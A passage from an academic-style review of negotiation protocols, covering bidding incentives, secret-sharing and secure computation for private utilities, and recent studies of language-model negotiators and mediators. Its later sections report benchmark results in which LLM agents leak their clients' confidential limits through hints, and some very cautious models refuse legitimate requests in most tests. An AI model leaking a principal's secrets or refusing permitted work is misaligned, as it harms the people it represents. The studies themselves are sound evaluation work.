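The mediator finds the agreement with the highest social welfare only if the bids are truthful, which all of these experiments assume. The rule that agents pay their winning bids discourages exaggeration. In the two-agent example, A prefers the agreement it values at 85 to the one it values at 70. If agents didn't have to pay, A could raise its bid of 85 to 95. This would raise the agreement's total from 145 to 155, and the mediator would choose it. A would gain 15 points, and B would lose 20. But if A has to pay 95 for an agreement worth 85, it loses 10.

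The same rule rewards agents for bidding too little. An honest A pays 70 for an agreement worth 70 to it and gains nothing. If A lowers both of its bids by 15, the mediator still picks the same agreement, and A keeps 15. This is the same shading that made the buyer and seller miss some deals in the split-the-difference auction, and here it can lead the mediator to pick a worse agreement. If B lowers its bid of 80 to 60 and leaves its other bid unchanged, the mediator switches to the other agreement, and the total value falls from 150 to 145.

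The payments are also missing from the reported results, which add up the agents' utilities without deducting what they paid. If designers dropped the payments, agents would have a reason to exaggerate. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2011), in *The Effect of Grouping Issues in Multiple Interdependent Issues Negotiation between Exaggerator Agents*, limited the number of strong votes to contain exaggeration in voting. Neither threshold adjustment nor the representative-based protocol puts a similar limit on bids.

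### Whether declared areas can be trusted

Threshold adjustment gives agents another reason to lie, because a larger revealed area means a smaller concession. In the earlier example, the agents had revealed areas of 100, 300 and 600. If the first agent adds false bids on 400 agreements that it expects nobody else to want, its area rises to 500 and the total to 1,400.

| Agent | Reduction with honest bids | Reduction after the first agent's false bids |
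|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 129 |
| Second | 140 | 157 |
| Third | 80 | 114 |

The first agent has disclosed nothing true about those 400 agreements, and the others must concede more because of them. Its only risk in lying is that a false bid wins and it has to pay for an agreement it does not want. An agent can also ignore a request to lower its threshold. The mediator receives only bids, so it cannot tell whether an agent is refusing to concede or has no agreements in the new range.

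In the representative-based protocol, an agent gives up nothing by declaring how much it could reveal. Agent 3 in the example gets 210 when the other two are representatives. If it replaced agent 2 and the agents used small steps, the first overlap would be at Q and agent 3 would get 600, so it has good reason to declare a huge area. The mediator could compare the declaration with the bids that follow, but an agent could pass that check by submitting false bids.

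If every agent made the largest possible declaration, the mediator's choice would be no better than random. Fujita and colleagues tested random selection, and it produced more failures and worse agreements than choosing the agents with the largest areas. The better results from choosing by area therefore depend on honest declarations.

Agents can also gain from false answers. Agent 3 could reject R, even though R is worth more to it than its reservation value, and then reject P as well. Once the thresholds fell to 600, the representatives could offer Q, which would nearly triple agent 3's utility. If several agents rejected acceptable agreements in this way, each waiting for a different one, the negotiation could fail. The near-zero failure rates were obtained with agents that accepted anything above their reservation value.

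### Is disclosure a fair price for influence?

Fujita and colleagues argue that the prospect of becoming a representative gives agents an incentive to disclose, and that the mediator can tell from the revealed areas which agents are cooperative. But in the first round every agent has the same threshold, so the differences in area come from the agents' utility functions. An agent with narrow tastes has fewer agreements worth more than 900 than an agent with broad tastes, so it looks uncooperative and must concede more, even though both have disclosed everything above the threshold.

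The scale of the utilities matters in the same way. If an agent doubled all its utilities, its preferences would stay the same, but more of its agreements would pass the threshold. It would seem more open, concede less and have a better chance of becoming a representative.

Choosing the agents with the largest areas probably worked well in the experiments because flexible agents have more bids that can overlap. That is a good reason to let them lead the search, but it makes it harder for an agent that is hard to please to gain influence. While a flexible agent can gain influence by listing agreements it likes, this agent has to offer agreements it hardly wants, and the other agents may then choose one of them.

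## Computing an agreement on encrypted utilities

A mediator that collects bids sees how much each agent values the agreements in them. Secure multi-party computation makes this disclosure unnecessary. It is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result. In a negotiation, the inputs are the agents' utilities, and the result is an agreement or a number that helps to find one.

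### Adding numbers that nobody can see

The methods tested in negotiation mostly rely on secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined to restore it. Suppose A and B from the three-issue example want to know the total utility of the agreement in which A wins only price. That agreement is worth 0.60 to A and 0.80 to B, or 60 and 80 in hundredths. Two mediators help them, and everyone keeps only the last three digits of each sum, so 1,060 becomes 60.

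| | First mediator | Second mediator | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pieces | 713 | 347 | 60 |
| B's pieces | 254 | 826 | 80 |
| Total | 967 | 173 | 140 |

A picks 713 at random as one piece and chooses the other so that the two add up to 60. B does the same for 80. Each mediator adds the two pieces it received and publishes the total. The two totals add up to 140, or 1.40. The first mediator has received only 713 from A and 254 from B. For every utility A might have, exactly one second piece would fit with 713, so the first mediator learns nothing about A's utility from its piece.

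Each mediator can add secret numbers by itself, but multiplying them takes messages. To multiply x and y, the mediators need two random secret numbers a and b, and must already hold pieces of a, b and their product. They publish x − a and y − b, which look random because nobody knows a or b, and use

xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

The mediators hold pieces of ab, a and b, and everything in brackets is public, so each can compute its piece of the answer alone. But every multiplication uses up a fresh a and b, which the mediators have to exchange messages to prepare. Comparing two secret numbers to find the larger takes many multiplications. A protocol that makes secret decisions therefore needs much more communication than one that only adds utilities.

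### Several mediators instead of one

*A Preliminary Result on Secure and Scalable Protocols for Multiple Issue Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2008) uses secret addition to search for agreements over interdependent issues. In its Distributed Mediator Protocol, several mediators divide the possible agreements among themselves, and each searches its own part by hill-climbing or simulated annealing. When a mediator reaches a possible agreement it has not valued before, it picks a group of k mediators, and every agent sends each of them a piece of its utility for that agreement. The group adds the pieces to recover the agreement's social welfare. When the search ends, each mediator reports the best agreement it found, and the best of these becomes the final agreement.

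The protocol uses a kind of secret sharing in which any k mediators can together recover the sum of the agents' utilities. If k is 2, each agent chooses a straight line whose value at x = 0 is its utility. A might choose 60 + 7x and B 80 + 5x. The first mediator gets the values at x = 1, which are 67 and 85, and adds them to get 152. The second gets 74 and 90, which add up to 164, and the third gets 81 and 95, which add up to 176. Any two of these totals determine the line 140 + 12x, whose value at x = 0 is the sum of the utilities, 140. A single mediator has only one point on each line, which is consistent with any value at x = 0. For larger k, the agents use curves that take k points to determine. Real systems also choose the numbers at random and let them wrap around, as in the first example.

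If k mediators pool their pieces instead of their totals, they can work out each agent's utility. A larger k makes such collusion less plausible but slows the search, because more mediators have to stop their own work whenever one of them needs a total.

### Votes first, totals later

The second protocol, Take it or Leave it, needs no secret sharing. The mediator starts from a random draft and asks every agent to compare it with neighbouring drafts. An agent answers "take it" if it prefers the neighbour and "leave it" if not. The mediator then moves to the neighbour with the most "take it" answers, breaking ties at random. It stops when everyone answers "leave it" or when the number of "take it" answers no longer changes.

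This is fast even with many agents, but it works poorly with few. If A and B both want every issue, any change that moves one issue gets one "take it", so the count doesn't help the mediator choose. An agent also cannot veto a change that hurts it, as Klein and colleagues' hill-climbers can. In the steps Fujita and colleagues published in 2008, the agents send the mediator their answers unencrypted, so the mediator can see which agent wants what. The agents could avoid this by submitting each answer as a secret-shared 1 or 0, since the mediator needs only the count.

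The Hybrid Secure Protocol combines votes with secret totals. In each part of the search space, the mediator first uses votes to reach a fairly good draft and then uses the totals to improve it. The mediator repeats this from different random starting points.

Fujita and colleagues compared the protocols in negotiations between six agents, averaging the results of 100 runs with random utility functions. Any four mediators could recover a total, so each agent had to send four pieces for every new draft and could send about 2,000 during an annealing search of 500 steps.

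| Protocol | Quality of agreements | Pieces each mediator handled |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed mediators, annealing | Used as the standard | Rose exponentially with the number of issues |
| Distributed mediators, hill-climbing | Fell sharply as issues were added | Far fewer |
| Take it or Leave it | Not high, but stable | None |
| Hybrid, annealing | Better than votes alone | Fewer than without the votes |
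| Hybrid, hill-climbing | Better than the annealing hybrid | Fewer than without the votes |

In the hybrid, hill-climbing did better than annealing because it never ends below its starting point, while annealing sometimes lost the gains from the votes. Part of the annealing hybrid's saving comes from running 50 search steps per start instead of 500.

The results rank the protocols but do not show how good the agreements were. Fujita and colleagues scored each protocol against distributed mediators with annealing, not against an optimiser that knew all the utility functions, so a score of 100% means only that a protocol did as well as that search. The journal article *Secure and Scalable Protocols for Multiple Issues Negotiations* (2010) also reports that the hybrid reaches high optimality with less communication than distributed mediators alone. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010) report high optimality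 and less communication for the hybrid with cone-shaped constraints too, which make the utility functions extremely nonlinear and the best agreement very hard to find.

### Fairness needs more than a total

The total does not show how evenly an agreement divides the gains. In the three-issue example, a split of 0.6 and 0.8 has the same total as one of 0.9 and 0.5.

Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *A Secure and Fair Protocol*, therefore separate efficiency from fairness. Their Secure and Fair Mediator Protocol first finds the Pareto-efficient agreements by combining a nonlinear search with secure computation. It then picks the one that scores best on "approximated fairness", a measure of fair division. In the example, the first step would find four agreements, and a rule favouring the most even division would pick the one in which A wins only price. Fujita and colleagues report that their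 protocol produces better outcomes and scales better than earlier protocols for interdependent issues.

The list of Pareto-efficient agreements is itself sensitive. With two agents, if one agreement on the list is better for A than another, it must be worse for B. If A saw the list, it could rank the agreements by its own preferences and reverse the order to get B's ranking. The protocol can avoid this by announcing only the final choice, but the mediators must not see the list either, since any of them could pass it on.

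Meng, Li and Qu (2016) designed a similar protocol for two agents. It passes utilities secretly and searches for Pareto-efficient agreements with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best drafts found so far. They report that using the Nash product helped.

### Subtracting one's own utility

The mediators in the hybrid protocol learn the total utility of every draft they evaluate, although *Preliminary Result on Secure Protocols for Multiple Issue Negotiation Problems* (2008), by Fujita, Ito and Klein, describes the protocol as "completely concealing agents' private information". If there are only two agents and A sees a total, A can subtract its own utility to get B's.

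If utilities are additive, a few totals reveal them all. Suppose the search starts from the draft in which A wins delivery and warranty, and changes one issue at a time.

| Change | Total before and after | Change in A's utility | Change in B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price moves to A | 0.6, 1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Warranty moves to B | 1.0, 1.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Delivery moves to B | 1.4, 1.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

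A knows the first two columns and subtracts to get the third. After three changes, A has B's exact weights, although no mediator saw any of B's utilities. In the same way, 101 totals would be enough to find B's weights for 100 independent items.

Interdependent issues limit what A learns, because each total then reveals B's utility for only one draft. A search of 500 steps could still reveal B's utilities for up to 500 drafts. Having more agents also protects privacy. With six agents, A learns only the combined utility of the other five, and five agents would have to pool their knowledge to expose the sixth.

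The agents in Fujita and colleagues' protocol do not automatically see the totals, but a single mediator could pass them to A. Requiring four mediators to recover a total therefore does not protect B from a dishonest mediator that helps A. Fujita and colleagues designed their protocols with this kind of collusion in mind.

A can learn something about B's utility function even if every mediator keeps the totals secret, because the agents have to see each draft to value it. If a hill-climbing search moves warranty from A to B and then continues from the new draft, A knows that the change raised the total. The change lowered A's utility by 0.1, so B's weight on warranty must be above 0.1.

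### Hiding the search itself

*Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) closes this gap by hiding the drafts, the totals and the decisions to accept or reject them. An earlier version did this for hill-climbing between two agents. The new one adds simulated annealing and handles up to 17 agents.

The agents decide together which items to include in an agreement. Each item uses part of a shared capacity, such as a budget, and each agent's utility is the sum of its private values for the chosen items. At the start, every agent splits its values into pieces and gives them to two mediators. The mediators can then evaluate any draft agreement without asking the agents, so the agents never see the drafts.

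This is practical because additive utilities need only one number per item. In Klein and colleagues' contracts with 100 interdependent clauses, each agent would have to share 5,050 numbers, and the mediators would have to multiply secret values to find out which pairs of clauses a draft contained. Sakuma and colleagues leave such utility functions for future work.

The search repeats the same steps up to 100 times:

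1. The mediators pick an item at random without learning which one, and add it to the draft or remove it.
2. They check that the new draft fits the capacity.
3. They calculate its total utility and compare it with the current one.
4. They keep the better draft, without learning which it was.

The last step relies on secret multiplication. If b is a secret number that is 1 when the new draft wins and 0 when it loses, each entry of the next draft is

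b × (new entry) + (1 − b) × (current entry)

The mediators do the same calculation in both cases, so neither their messages nor the time they take reveals the decision. In the overview of the protocol, a third mediator generates the drafts, which would let it see part of the search. In the detailed description, however, even the choice of item is kept secret.

Annealing also has to accept some losses at random. The usual rule uses an exponential function to accept small losses more often than large ones, but evaluating that function on secret numbers takes a lot of computation. Sakuma and colleagues replace it with a fixed acceptance rate for each temperature, so the search accepts a loss of 50 points as often as a loss of 5. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when the difference between drafts is large.

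### What it cost to hide the search

They ran the hidden search on a laptop with 2 to 17 agents, and did the same with an older design in the style of Fujita, Ito and Klein, where everyone can see the drafts. These are the figures for 17 agents.

| | Drafts visible | Every step hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Time, annealing | 677 seconds | 10,659 seconds |
| Messages, annealing | 71 GB | 2.3 TB |
| Messages, hill-climbing | 81 GB | 1.7 TB |

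Hiding every step took almost 16 times as long with annealing, about three hours instead of eleven minutes, and needed about 32 times as much communication. All the messages stayed inside one laptop, so the times include no network delays. Sending 2.3 TB over a single one-gigabit-per-second connection would add about five hours.

The 71 GB for the older design is surprisingly high. If 17 agents each send two pieces for each of 100 drafts, they send 3,400 numbers, well under a megabyte. Much of the traffic probably comes from the software. Sakuma and colleagues used MASCOT, which protects privacy even against participants that break the rules. But they assume that their mediators are semi-honest, meaning that the mediators follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. A method built for semi-honest mediators should need less communication, at least for the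 visible design.

They also timed the main steps of the hidden annealing search, averaging 15 runs for each number of agents. The table shows totals calculated from their figures.

| Agents | Total for the timed steps | Share spent generating random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 seconds | 33% |
| 4 | 140 seconds | 29% |
| 8 | 500 seconds | 28% |
| 16 | 7,527 seconds | 70% |

With 16 agents, calculating their utilities took less than 5% of the time. Nearly all the rest went into choosing items, making decisions and updating drafts in secret.

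Sakuma and colleagues estimate that the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the number should quadruple the time. However, the timed steps took 15 times as long with 16 agents as with 8. The laptop, which had 11 processor cores and 18 GB of memory, may have run short of capacity. Separate computers might avoid that problem but would add network delays. The measurements are too few to predict how long a negotiation between 30 agents would take.

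### Whether the agreements were good

Sakuma and colleagues write in their abstract that the protocol handled 17 agents "while maintaining agreement quality", but they did not measure the utility of the agreements. Their experiments measured time, message volume and the number of communication rounds.

Encrypting the utilities plausibly does not worsen the agreements that hill-climbing finds, because an encrypted search that makes the same random choices as an unencrypted one reaches the same agreement. That agreement can still be poor, since hill-climbing can get stuck. Suppose an agreement has a capacity of 10. Item X uses all of it and is worth 12 to the agents together, while Y and Z use 5 each and are worth 10 each. If the search adds X first, it has no room for Y or Z, and it will not remove X because that would lower the total. It stops at 12, although Y and Z together are worth 20.

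Annealing could escape by removing X, but it needs many drafts. Klein and colleagues' annealers needed about 800 for their contracts, while Sakuma and colleagues' search stops after 100. If each draft takes minutes to process, as it did with 17 agents, there is strong pressure to stop early, which makes the agreement worse. This search loss comes from the time encryption adds, even though the mediators have all the information they need.

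The annealing rule also appears to contain a misprint. Sakuma and colleagues define Δ as the new draft's total minus the current one's, and accept the new draft if Δ is below zero or if a random number falls below the fixed rate. As printed, the rule always accepts a worse draft and only sometimes accepts a better one. The program may well have used the correct sign, but the figures for time and message volume would be much the same with either sign.

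### Finding out first whether a deal exists

In *Achieving Fairness in Private Contract Negotiation*, Frikken and Atallah (2005) consider two parties negotiating a contract with several clauses. Each has private rules about which terms it can accept and how much it wants them. Before the parties search for an agreement, a secure computation checks whether any contract is acceptable to both parties. If none is, they learn only that, and they avoid disclosing information in a search that could not succeed.

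Buron and colleagues' matching step does the same for a single price, but it relies on a trusted third party that sees both reservation values. Frikken and Atallah replace the third party with a calculation the two sides carry out together.

If a deal is possible, a second computation finds a contract that both sides can accept. If there are several good candidates, it picks one at random with equal probability, and neither side can influence the choice. To choose among three contracts, for example, each side can submit a secret 0, 1 or 2. The computation adds the two numbers, divides by three and uses the remainder to pick the contract. Each contract has a one-in-three chance as long as at least one side picks its number at random and neither sees the other's number first.

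A random draw among all acceptable agreements can lower the total utility, so the draw has to be limited to good candidates. Suppose A and B in the three-issue example each accept anything worth at least 0.3. Four agreements qualify, with totals of 1.4, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0, so a draw among all four would average 1.2, or 86% of the maximum. A draw between the best two would always give 1.4 and would decide only who gets delivery.

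### Collusion and trusted hardware

In all these protocols, enough dishonest mediators can undo the secrecy. Sakuma and colleagues' two mediators could recover every agent's values by combining their pieces, and the agents couldn't detect it. The mediators therefore need to be independent in practice, for example by being run by rival companies. If one company runs both, the agents are trusting it as they would an ordinary mediator.

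Trusted hardware can also keep a mediator from reading its inputs. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program inside, and the agents check this statement before sending the program their encrypted utilities. The program works on unencrypted numbers inside the sealed area, so it can run a long annealing search over interdependent utilities without terabytes of messages. However, the agents have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and attackers have extracted secrets from such processors by observing their timing or memory use.

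### False inputs

A secure computation gives the right answer for the numbers the agents enter, whether or not these are their true utilities. If a protocol maximises the total and A multiplies all its utilities by ten, A wins all three issues and the true total falls from 1.4 to 1.0. The mediators can prevent this particular lie without seeing A's weights by adding their pieces of the three weights and publishing the result, which must be 1. A can still move weight from one issue to another. Encryption does not remove A's incentive to do so, and it makes lies harder to detect because nobody sees the inputs.

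Zero-knowledge proofs can guard against some false inputs. Such a proof convinces others that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. For example, if a bank has signed a record of Alice's savings, her agent could prove that they exceed $2,500 without disclosing the amount. But no record shows how much Alice would pay for a lower deductible, so her agent could prove only that it had entered a number in the permitted range, or that it had followed the protocol.

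### Repeated probing

An agent can learn far more by running a computation many times than by running it once. Suppose a protocol reveals only whether a seller's limit is at or below a buyer's, and the buyer's limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. The seller first claims a limit of $51, then halves the remaining range with each new claim, and finds the buyer's exact limit in at most seven runs.

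Making every match binding does not solve the problem. The seller can start at $100 and lower its claim by a dollar after each failure. If the buyer's limit is $62, the first match comes on the 39th run and commits the buyer to a deal that gives it no gain. The buyer could refuse to repeat the test, but if the seller then claimed too high a limit, both sides would lose the deal. Any offers the two sides exchange openly before or after the computation would still leak information.

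### The final result

Sakuma and colleagues' protocol ends by revealing the agreement and its social welfare, the sum of the agents' utilities. With two agents, each can then work out the other's utility for that agreement. If the protocol announced that A wins only price and that the sum is 1.4, A would subtract its own 0.6 and learn that B gets 0.8. If A also knew that B's utility was additive, with weights summing to 1, it would know that B's weight on price was 0.2.

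Repeated negotiations make this worse. Suppose the same two agents negotiate again with a larger capacity, and the new agreement contains the same items plus one more. A can subtract its own utility from each total, and the difference between the results is B's exact value for the extra item. The agents can carry out an agreement without knowing its total utility, so the protocol could leave it out.

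## Language-model negotiators and intermediaries

In the protocols described so far, an agent can send only an offer, a vote, a bid or an encrypted number. Language-model agents usually negotiate in ordinary sentences, which also convey reasons, hints and tone. An agent that lowers its asking price to $13,000 discloses one price its client would accept. If it adds that the client is moving abroad on Friday, the buyer also learns that the client may accept less on Thursday.

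*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car sale. The seller asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and has told her agent to hide both her minimum and her eagerness to sell. The agent might state the minimum when the buyer asks for it. It might remark that she "seems pretty motivated", which contains no number but gives the buyer a reason to hold out for a lower price. Or it might reveal nothing in the conversation but then draft an advertisement saying that she would take $12,000. A filter that searched the conversation for that figure would catch only the direct statement.

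### Sentences as evidence

What agents say can also help them reach agreement. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, added dialogue to Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian model, which estimates preferences from offers alone. A language model reads each message and notes which issue or option the speaker mentions and whether the speaker favours it. The method assumes that agents are more likely to speak up for issues that matter more to them. If an agent's weights on price, delivery and warranty are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the chance that a statement of interest concerns warranty is

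P(warranty) = w₃ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The estimator multiplies this by the probability of the offer that came with the message, and updates its beliefs as before.

In the earlier example, after three offers from B, A gave B's true weights a probability of 71% if it had guessed well how fast B concedes, and 5% if it had guessed badly. Suppose B now says that it cares about warranty, which has a true weight of 0.5. The 71% rises to 75%, and the 5% to 9%. If B instead falsely claims to care about price, the 71% falls to 64%. One sentence changes the estimate only a little, but these changes can add up over a conversation.

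Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a negotiation among six parties planning a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. GPT-4.1 played every party, and they ran 500 negotiations with each method. The error in the table is the mean squared error of the leading party's estimates of the other parties' scores.

| How all six parties estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed, including both with a veto | Error |
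|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | – |
| Bayesian, from offers | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayesian, from offers and messages | 62% | 89% | 159 |
| Language model guessed the scores | 32% | 69% | 163 |

Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian model of offers. Messages raised the rate of full agreement by six percentage points but lowered the rate of agreement among at least five parties. When only the leading party made estimates, messages raised full agreement only from 45% to 46%. They also made the estimates worse for one of the five opponents, the mayor. The language model's direct guesses were almost as accurate as the best method's estimates but led to the fewest agreements, so lower average error does not guarantee more agreements.

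The method assumes that agents mostly tell the truth. Konishi and colleagues suggest that a later version could give less weight to an agent's words when they conflict with its offers.

### MAGPIE

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can act on private information without revealing it, using a benchmark of 200 tasks with three to seven agents each. In one task, four parties negotiate a plan to add at least 400 megawatts of renewable power to a grid, for at most $500 million and with consumer rates rising by no more than 7%. A commissioner called Ben knows that a secret data centre will raise demand by 15%. He has to argue for more capacity and an early deal without explaining why. In a run with GPT-5, Ben told another party about "urgent pressures" and a huge new project.

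The agents can write to each other privately or as a group, make proposals and keep notes. The negotiation ends when everyone accepts the same proposal, or after ten rounds. Juneja and colleagues ran the tasks with two kinds of instructions. Explicit instructions listed the facts to hide and the penalties for disclosing them, while implicit ones left agents to infer from the context which facts were sensitive. They then used GPT-5 to judge from each transcript whether a reader could fully or partly infer each private fact.

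| Model | Facts leaked, implicit | Facts leaked, explicit | Consensus, implicit | Consensus, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% | 9.2% |

Explicit instructions lowered leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 10.1 for GPT-5. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate under explicit instructions, but the detailed results show that this was its rate under implicit ones.) Most leaks were hints, and no model fully disclosed more than 13% of its private facts, so a rule against stating a secret would have prevented only a minority of the leaks.

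Consensus was rare, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro it was even rarer with explicit instructions. Reaching unanimity within ten rounds is hard, so Juneja and colleagues also scored each negotiation's last proposal by the share of the task's requirements it met. These scores tended to rise with leakage. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally scored highest, so a more capable model can leak less and still make better proposals.

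### Whether discreet agents agree less

In tests of models from 2026, the effect of withholding information on the quality of agreements depends on what the other side does with that information. Agents in Zou and colleagues' calendar experiments cooperate to schedule meetings. In the tests where some commitments were more disruptive to move than others, models that disclosed less tended to schedule fewer meetings.

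| Model | Leakage score | Meetings scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9 | 84% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.6 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 | 77% |

The differences in scheduling are small, and because the models worked in mixed groups, each model's success also depended on its partners. The kind of information withheld also mattered. GPT-5.4 Mini reported its free times at least as often as other models but mentioned its own costs or constraints less often (6% compared with 29%). It also had the least even division of disruption, probably because its partners could not tell which changes would be costly for it.

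The pattern reverses when the counterpart exploits what it learns. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, medical bills and other matters for a client against a scripted counterpart. If a model revealed its client's limit, the counterpart offered exactly that amount and refused to move. The models' disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80% of negotiations. On average, the six models with the lowest rates reached a deal in about two-thirds of their negotiations, compared with half for the six with the highest rates.

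Weaker models may simply be worse at both keeping secrets and closing deals, so Liu added one sentence stating the client's limit to the agent's first message in two models. Their deal rates fell by 18 and 11 percentage points. In cases where the agent reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had not revealed the limit on its own, adding the sentence reduced the client's gain by about 30% of the best gain a loyal agent could have achieved. Liu designed the script to be harsher than current language models.

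Making a model more cautious can still reduce the number of deals it makes. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a set of loyalty rules written by Li and Shi, the agent committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. Li and Shi found a similar tension across 13 models. Three very cautious models leaked in 3% of tests but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67%. Nine others leaked in 12% and failed to carry out such requests in 14%.

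An agent can close most of its deals and still serve its client badly. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models closed almost every purchase, but at prices that gave the seller nearly all of the gains.

Longer conversations also give agents more chances to leak private information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested older open-weight models and found that leakage rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six. Models that reasoned before answering leaked slightly more than versions that did not, but they also shared more of the information the task required.

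### A mediator that arrives after the deal

Two sides that are afraid to share secrets with each other may be willing to share them with a mediator. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a language model in this role in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. An information fiduciary is a third party that receives each side's secrets and is legally or technically prevented from using or disclosing them to that side's detriment.

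The mediator starts only after the two sides have agreed on a deal. While the price is still open, a buyer with an upcoming product launch hides the deadline, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and the seller can reveal that they want a quick sale. The mediator can then propose an early closing date, and if either side rejects it, the original deal stands. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment that supports this reasoning. Suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time after winning the contract, but 42% of the time when asked before the auction.

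In their own experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over a web domain. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. The first agreement was final for some pairs. For the rest, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could see the agreement and the earlier chat but not the person's confidential instructions, though people could describe them or paste them in. Another GPT-4.1 agent then read both interviews and wrote one replacement agreement.

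The other side never sees the interview, but the proposal can reveal some of what was said in it. For example, a new clause requiring payment within two days suggests that the seller needs cash. Revealing this does less harm after the price is settled, but it could still hurt the seller in a later negotiation with the same buyer.

Both people accepted the proposed replacement agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They mainly added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. All 75 proposals had terms besides the price, compared with 12 of the original agreements. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it, and they also found the agreement fairer.

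The high acceptance rate suggests that most people thought the new terms were at least as good as the old ones. But Yang and Nyarko did not score the agreements, so how much value the mediator added is unknown. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, which the other group did not get, or from hearing beforehand that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko also did not measure how much private information the proposals revealed or test whether people could gain by lying in the interview.

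Earlier systems for improving finished deals had less success. In one study of Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, 163 pairs reached inefficient agreements, and only 21 of them later improved theirs. Pairs had to reopen the talks themselves, and Inspire relied on preferences they had stated before negotiating. The language model asked about current interests and drafted the new agreement, so each person only had to accept or reject it.

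### AutoMed

Chalamish and Kraus (2010), in *AutoMed*, built a mediator that takes part during the negotiation. Each side confidentially ranks the issues by importance and orders the possible values of each issue. In a trial with 24 pairs, people found ranking easier than assigning numerical utilities, and it took about three and a half minutes on average, compared with just over five.

AutoMed turns the rankings into scores by assuming that the values of an issue are evenly spaced. If a job applicant gives salary an importance of 5 and the options are 7,000, 12,000 and 20,000, the options score 0, 2.5 and 5. The gap between 12,000 and 20,000 may matter much more to the applicant than this even spacing implies, but a ranking cannot show that.

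AutoMed then ranks all possible agreements separately by each side's scores. From those that each side prefers to the other's latest offer, it picks the one with the best combined rank in the two lists. It sends this proposal to both sides if it predicts that doing so will help. If the sides agree on a deal that it rates as inefficient, it suggests a better one, and the original stands unless both accept the change.

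Chalamish and Kraus tested the automated mediator AutoMed on 41 pairs of students, who played Britain and Zimbabwe in talks about a tobacco treaty. All 21 pairs with AutoMed reached a full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 without it. Talks took about 12 minutes with AutoMed and 17 without it. Seven of the pairs accepted one of AutoMed's own proposals, and some of the other negotiators said it had helped them find a solution.

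The researchers assigned everyone's preferences and entered the rankings into AutoMed themselves. The test therefore shows what a mediator can do with accurate rankings, but not whether people would honestly tell it their preferences.

AutoMed works from a fixed list of issues and collects only each side's ranking of them. A language model can identify terms that nobody thought to list, but to do so it collects people's own descriptions of their circumstances, which may be far more sensitive than a ranking. An auditor with both rankings could also check that AutoMed followed its rules, which are open to inspection, but could not check a language model's choice of proposal in the same way.

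### One confidant for both sides

The main argument for a shared confidant is that it keeps each side's secrets from the counterpart, who has the most to gain from them. It can also compare both sides' interests directly, without a long exchange of offers that might reveal them. But the confidant then holds all the sensitive information, and *AgentSocialBench* (2026) reports that when agents communicate through a central coordinator, the risk of leakage concentrates there. In its tests, teaching agents to describe secrets in abstract terms also made them discuss those subjects more, and total leakage rose. Telling a shared confidant to be vague is therefore a poor safeguard.

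Whoever operates the model may be able to read what people tell it. Yang and Nyarko kept the transcripts of interviews with people who had agreed to take part in research, and later had GPT-5.5 sort 152 of them by what each person wanted. A commercial operator with similar records could study how much its customers would pay, or lose the records in a security breach. Encrypted computation and trusted hardware can limit the operator's access, and deleting the transcripts after each deal would reduce the amount of data a breach could expose.

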